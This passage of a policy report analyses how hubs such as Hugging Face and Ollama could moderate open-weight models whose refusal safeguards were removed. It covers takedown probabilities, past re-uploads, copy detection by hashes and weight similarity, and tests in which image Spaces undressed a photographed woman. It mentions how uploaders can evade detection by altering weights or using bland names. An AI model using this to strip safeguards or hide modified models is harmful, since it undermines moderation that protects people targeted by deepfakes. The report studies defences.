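None of these clauses mentions whether a model refuses requests. Hugging Face lists thousands of models openly tagged "abliterated" or "uncensored", so it evidently doesn't think a modified chatbot breaks the rule on malicious code just because it will write malware on request. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) may explain why. It makes consent the central value, including the consent of people whose identities a model represents. Someone who appears in a fake nude never agreed to it, but it is much harder to name a person whose consent is missing when a hobbyist publishes a text model that doesn't refuse.

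In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks while many other models without safeguards stayed up. Hugging Face probably removed it because the marketing showed the producer's purpose. If so, producers can stay within the rules by describing their models more blandly.

Hugging Face can delete content, disable access to it, or suspend or close the account. According to ConductAtlas, the company's enforcement steps also include "unranking" content, which presumably leaves a model online but makes it harder to find. The company learns about many violations from users. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion about it. Others can then check the complaint, but people who want the model can also see that they should download it soon. A woman who finds a model trained on her face may not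 want to complain in public, and Hassan asked the company how such a person should contact it.

Ollama offers complainants much less. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in March, require lawful use and forbid users from transmitting "harmful, offensive, or illegal content". The company removes material that infringes copyright and can end a user's access for any reason with notice. The terms have no specific rule on models whose safeguards someone has removed. Ollama's own library includes the Dolphin models, so the company evidently doesn't regard them as harmful content.

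Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion has not changed Hugging Face's written rules so far. ConductAtlas captured the content policy in August 2026, before the deal was announced on 3 September, and had recorded no change by 21 October. The policy is still dated 10 April 2025. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Huang (2026) promised that the platform would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder" but did not mention modified ones.

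Hugging Face's new owner could enforce the content policy much more strictly without rewriting it. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it’s too late* describes the removal of a modified GLM-5.3 for breaking the policy, which the security publication Hive Security reported in October. Hive Security found no evidence that Nvidia was involved. The policy already allowed Hugging Face to remove such a model, and it also lets the company extend moderation to new kinds of content as machine learning develops, according to ConductAtlas.

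### The takedown arithmetic

If a model exists in n copies and the hubs remove each with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy survives is:

chance of survival = 1 − q^n

With q = 0.9 and four copies, this is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With ten copies it is 65%.

| Copies | Each removed with probability 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 94% | 34% | 4% |
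| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |
| 73 | Almost 100% | 99.95% | 52% |

The average original has 2.4 repackaged copies, so four copies is close to typical. The last row is the number of copies of the model that Venice.ai commissioned. To keep the chance that at least one of ten copies survives at 5%, the hubs would have to remove each copy with 99.5% probability.

Even a 90% removal rate may be too optimistic. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that Hugging Face removed some but not all of the models made for sexual deepfakes that Transformer had identified, even though Transformer had sent it their addresses.

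The formula assumes that each copy's survival is independent of the others', which is doubtful because copies on the same hub have the same moderators and rules. If Hugging Face decides that a model breaks its policy and searches for every version, it may remove ten copies as easily as one, and the chance that at least one survives would then be near 10%.

Each hub decides separately whether to remove its copies, and some may never decide. Suppose eight of ten copies are on Hugging Face, one is on ModelScope and one is in Ollama's library. Hugging Face has a 90% chance of removing all eight of its copies, and the other two companies each have a 30% chance of removing theirs. The chance that all ten disappear is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 8%, so at least one copy survives 92% of the time. The number of organisations that must act matters more than the number of files. Lin and colleagues found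 about a third of the uncensored models they studied on smaller hubs as well, so more than one organisation often has to act.

A takedown can also create copies, because people who hear that a model may disappear download it, and some upload it elsewhere. Qazinform quotes a blogger who urged his readers to download the open models they cared about from Hugging Face "while you still can", although the company had no plan to close. No hub can delete copies on private disks, and anyone who has one could upload it again.

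When people keep putting a model back, it is more useful to ask how much of the time it is available. If the hub takes R days on average to find and remove each upload, and someone replaces it after U days, then:

share of time available = R / (R + U)

If a hub takes twelve days to remove each copy of a model and a replacement appears three days after each removal, the model is available 80% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the hub would have to find and remove each new upload within about eight hours.

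### What came back after four removals

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes videos, published GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned an open model called GPT-J on more than three years of posts from a 4chan message board known for racist abuse. GPT-J had no refusal training to remove, so the fine-tuning added hatefulness without breaking a safeguard. Hugging Face first restricted access and then disabled downloads, reportedly after more than 1,000 people or programs had fetched the file. Copies moved to file-sharing networks, and by early 2023 the instructions for a popular free program for running models pointed users to them.

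A developer may also want to withdraw its own model. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day, explaining that it had missed a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights and soon uploaded them to Hugging Face under their own accounts, and the model later appeared in Ollama's library. The licence allowed anyone to redistribute the weights, so Microsoft had no obvious copyright complaint against the people who did.

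The best-documented reappearance of removed models involves image models. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a hub for image generators, announced a ban on models of real people. It gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. According to 404 Media, users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and they sped up once the ban was official. They copied the models to Hugging Face, where 404 Media counted about 5,000 that summer. Civitai's notice was fair to people with lawful models, but it also gave the archivists time to copy the banned ones.

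Triangle104, the second-largest repackager in the 10a Labs survey, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers finished collecting data in March 2026, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published. 10a Labs writes that these persist as downstream copies, but it reports no search after the removal. It also doesn't explain who removed the account or why. Copies may remain on private disks and other hubs, as may versions of the same models made by other accounts. A researcher could check by searching for each of the 936 again, but nobody seems to have published such a check.

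| Model or account | Who acted | Where copies turned up | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan, 2022 | Hugging Face | File-sharing networks | Within months |
| WizardLM-2, 2024 | Its developer | Other Hugging Face accounts, later Ollama | Within days |
| Models of real people, 2025 | Civitai | Hugging Face, about 5,000 models | Within about two months |
| Triangle104, 2026 | Unclear | Not measured | Not measured |

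These cases are a biased sample because reporters would not have covered a model that vanished for good after 50 downloads. The number of downloads before removal probably matters a lot. Suppose 100 people a day download a model, and one in 1,000 of them would upload it again after a removal. If the hub removes it after one day, the chance that at least one such person has a copy is 1 − 0.999^100, or 10%. After ten days it is 63%, and after 30 days 95%. Microsoft's model drew so much attention that a single day was too long, but an unknown producer's upload may stay obscure for weeks.

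### How a hub can recognise a copy

To remove every copy of a model, a hub must first identify the copies. The simplest method is to compute a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single bit of a file gives it a completely different one. A hub can use hashes to block exact re-uploads with almost no computation. But quantization changes the stored weights, so a compressed copy has a different hash from the original, as does the same model in another file format. Anyone can also deliberately avoid a match by altering one weight.

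An ancestry test compares the weights themselves. It treats each model as a long list of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Identical lists score 1, and models that different companies trained separately should score near 0. If compression adds rounding errors about 10% as large as a typical weight, the score falls only to 1/√(1 + 0.1²), or about 0.995, so the test can still show that a compressed copy is related to the original.

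Similarity to the official weights shows only that a model descends from, say, Llama 3.3, as many harmless models do. To find copies of one modified version, the hub can subtract the official weights from both the known version and the suspect file, then compare what remains. Suppose the tampering changed the weights by 1% of their typical size and compressing the copy then added errors of 10%. If the errors are unrelated to the edit, the two remainders have a similarity of about 0.1, far above the 0.00001 or so that two unrelated remainders would typically have in a model with 8 billion weights.

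These figures are illustrations, and an uploader who wants to hide a copy can do more than compress it. Reordering a model's internal units consistently scrambles the list without changing the model's answers, and so does the kind of rescaling that Rosati and colleagues used in their experiments. The hub would have to undo such changes before comparing models. A small add-on file, like the one Volkov made for Llama 3, isn't a copy of the model, so the hub would need to compare it with other add-ons. Casper and colleagues list testing where models come from as an open technical problem for open-weight models.

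A hub also can't tell from a model's ancestry whether it still refuses harmful requests, so it has to test the model on a set of them. If each test cost 10 cents, testing the more than 3 million models that Huang says are on Hugging Face would cost about $300,000, which the company could afford. Errors are the harder problem. By 10a Labs' count, about 12,000 of those models, or 0.4%, result from the removal of safeguards. A test that is right 99% of the time would catch 11,880 of them but also flag about 29,900 others, so only 28% of the flagged models would be ones with safeguards removed.

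Combining the tests would cut the false alarms. A model that never had safeguards fails the refusal test, but the hub can rule out tampering because none of the model's ancestors refused either. A model that a company fine-tuned on its own harmless data is harder to clear, because such fine-tuning sometimes weakens refusals by accident and the result looks the same as mild tampering.

A maker's intent shows up, if at all, in a model's name and description. These are weak evidence of what the model does, since a maker can call a clumsy edit "uncensored" or give a dangerous one a bland name. Keyword searches did much worse than the classifier Lin and colleagues trained. GitHub judges synthetic-media projects in context, including how their makers configure and market them. A set of weights has no configuration to inspect, so only the marketing is left to judge.

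Labels also help people who spread modified models. Triangle104 chose what to repackage by looking for words such as "uncensored" in model descriptions. If producers dropped those words to avoid moderators, repackagers who search this way would miss their models, and so would anyone else searching for those words. A rule would reduce casual downloads even if its only effect was to make producers drop the labels.

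### Large repackagers and default libraries

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so 10a Labs suggests that changes at those accounts would affect more of the supply than the same action against producers. The counts support this for existing files. The largest account alone made 2,905 copies. Deleting as many originals would mean acting against nearly 500 producers, even starting with the most prolific, because 61% of the 1,055 producers published only one model.

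As long as the original model stays online, anyone can remake a missing copy. At least 1,010 other accounts repackage models, and each would have to make about three more copies to replace the largest account's output over 26 months. Popular models would probably have new copies within days, but obscure ones might not, because the largest account makes copies for anyone who asks and users would have to find another volunteer.

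Closing an account would also remove its unmodified models. In the 10a Labs data, modified models make up 80% of the largest account's output and made up 74% of Triangle104's. The third-largest account belongs to a student and has 364 modified copies among more than 26,000 models. 10a Labs puts the modified share at 6%, though these counts imply about 1%. Closing this account would remove roughly 70 other models for each modified one. The hub could avoid this by deleting only the modified copies, but it would have to recognise them.

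Removing a model from a default library may be more effective. Many applications rely on Dolphin because Ollama's library includes it. If Ollama withdrew the Dolphin models, new installations of those applications would fail until somebody changed the instructions. But Ollama can also fetch compressed models directly from Hugging Face, so the change might be a single line. Existing users would be unaffected because the file is already on their computers.

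Removing a model from a default library mainly affects people who would have used whatever came first. Many of them are programmers who never chose a modified model for its lack of refusals and would probably accept another if the instructions named one.

### AI Forensics and the tools that hubs run

Hugging Face also runs models. Its Spaces feature lets people build small applications that others use in a web browser without receiving the weights. The hub then has the same powers as a company that hosts a chatbot, so it can't excuse inaction by saying that nobody can recall a downloaded file.

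*Unmoderated by Design* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face in July. The researchers tested the nine models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant on 25 June. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and one plain request to show her topless, without trying to get around any safeguard. Seven complied. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the requests or the uploaded pictures.

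The researchers then created their own Spaces, which looked like ordinary image editors but only recorded visitors' requests. Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* reports 1,081 submissions within a week. Of these, 73% (about 790) were sexual, although the researchers had not labelled the Spaces as being for adult content. About 83% of the sexual requests (roughly 655) sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 95% of the targets were women. About 6.7% of the sexual requests (roughly 53) involved a minor.

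Nine models and one prompt make a small test, though the seven successes are more worrying because the prompt was simple. The 1,081 submissions can't be counted as 1,081 people, since one visitor can submit many pictures. A free and anonymous image editor may also attract people whom other sites have turned away, so the 73% probably doesn't describe Hugging Face's visitors in general. But 53 requests involving minors in one week is a serious result however many people used the tool, which nobody had advertised for that purpose.

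Hugging Face reportedly told journalists that it couldn't filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked it to name the technical limits and to reply by 20 August. On 5 August AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images, and said it had found some that could. Both claims could be true, because testing each of a million independent applications once with a harmless synthetic picture takes much less work than reading every request to them. AI Forensics presents its prototype as proof that detection is feasible, but a hub would also need to know how many Spaces the prototype misses and how many it wrongly flags.

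### The EU and UK rules

The EU amended its AI rules in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the changes add bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026. The AI Act's existing prohibitions cover anyone who places a banned AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it, even if the system is free and open-source. If the new bans follow this pattern, they clearly cover the maker of a Space that undresses people.

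A bare file of weights is a harder case because the AI Act treats a model as a component of a system, not as a system. The hub's legal position is also unsettled. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content isn't liable for illegal material it doesn't know about and has no general duty to look for it. Once it knows, it must act quickly to keep that protection. Hugging Face's policy tells users they can take moderation disputes to a certified out-of-court body, as the Digital Services Act provides, so the company appears to accept that this Act binds it. A list of offending Spaces from a group like AI Forensics could give the hub the knowledge that triggers its duty to act.

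The UK offence comes from the Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025. As introduced, the offence covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply an image generator made or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. New UK offences often take effect only on a date that ministers set after Parliament passes the law, so prosecutors may have to wait before they can use them.

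A hub that lets people download a file could be "supplying" it. UK law on offences of this kind usually protects a host that didn't know what it was storing and removed it promptly after finding out, so a hub would probably be at risk only if it ignored a report. Testing whether a model can produce abuse images is also difficult, because the test may itself produce one. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised bodies carry out such tests.

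The EU bans and the UK offence both concern images, so they don't cover an abliterated text model that will explain how to make a poison, or most of the modified models in the 10a Labs survey. For those models, a hub has only its own policy to rely on.

### Friction, search ranking and gated access

Hugging Face already has some tools milder than deletion. In a list of its measures, it says it promotes licences that restrict use and offers a "Not For All Audiences" tag. Tagged pages show a warning that visitors can click through, according to ConductAtlas. The warning may spare people content they don't want to see, but it doesn't stop anyone who wants the model from getting it.

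Unranking a modified model, so that it no longer appears in the hub's search results, should stop more people than deleting it if someone is likely to upload it again. Suppose 10,000 people want the model: 6,000 will use only what the hub's search shows them, 3,000 will follow a forum link to the model's page, and 1,000 will look on other sites or file-sharing networks. Unranking the model stops the first 6,000. Deleting it stops 9,000, unless someone uploads it again and the new copy appears in the search results, in which case nearly everyone can get it. If the chance of that is a, deletion stops about 9,000 × (1 − a) people on average, which is more than unranking only if a is below one third.

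This comparison assumes that unranking doesn't provoke copying, which is plausible because the page stays up and there is less to protest about. But unranking is hard for outsiders to check. Qazinform cites a technology blogger's worry that Nvidia might give its own products more visibility in search results. If the hub unranks models without publishing a reason, users can't tell a safety decision from a commercial one.

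Gated access requires people to log in, identify themselves and sometimes wait for approval before downloading a model. On Hugging Face, the publisher usually decides whether to gate a model. Most people who release modified models want as many users as possible, so the hub would have to impose gating. A record of names should deter someone planning a crime more than it deters a security researcher. Gating works best with a small group, since anyone approved can leak the file, as someone did with Meta's first LLaMA model.

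Restricting modified models can hinder lawful users. Hugging Face faced a similar problem in July 2026, when commercial models refused to analyse an attacker's commands and its team turned to an open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). That model was unmodified, so a ban on modified ones would not have stopped the team, but other defenders may need a modified model. In NPR's story on abliterated models, a counterterrorism researcher suggests that police could use one to simulate terrorist attacks, and the head of an AI security company gives catching bad actors as another use.

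Researchers also use public modified copies, as Young and Russinovich did in their experiments. When removing refusal costs a few dollars, a researcher can replace a deleted copy, but the replacement won't be identical, so others can't use it to check the original result. A hub could keep deleted models in a gated archive for researchers, but people would want to steal those files, so the archive would need better security than an ordinary repository.

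Deletion has a limited effect on ordinary modified models because they are easy to replace. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if platforms take down abliterated models. Anyone whose preferred model has been deleted can use the tool to modify the official release again. Deletion should be more effective against a model that someone has trained at length in a dangerous subject, because fewer people could make a replacement or would want to publish one. But the hub would have to find the model while its downloads were still in the dozens, and its maker would have little reason to label it.
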